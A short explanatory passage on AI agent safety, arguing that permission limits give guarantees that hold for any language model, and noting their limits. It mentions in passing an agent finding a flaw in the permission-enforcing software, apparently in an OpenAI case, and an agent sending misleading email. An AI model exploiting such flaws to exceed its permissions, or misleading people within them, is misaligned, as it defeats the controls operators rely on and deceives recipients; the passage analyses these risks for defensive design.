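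For some harms, developers don't need to predict the agent's behaviour. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, and none of its actions can change its permissions, then "the agent has no permission to delete the database" is an inductive invariant, which holds after any number of steps and for any language model. The proof concerns the software that enforces the permission, which has an exact description, unlike the websites and people the agent deals with. The proof fails if that software has a flaw that the agent can find, as happened in OpenAI's case. It also covers only harms that a permission can prevent, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a misleading one.
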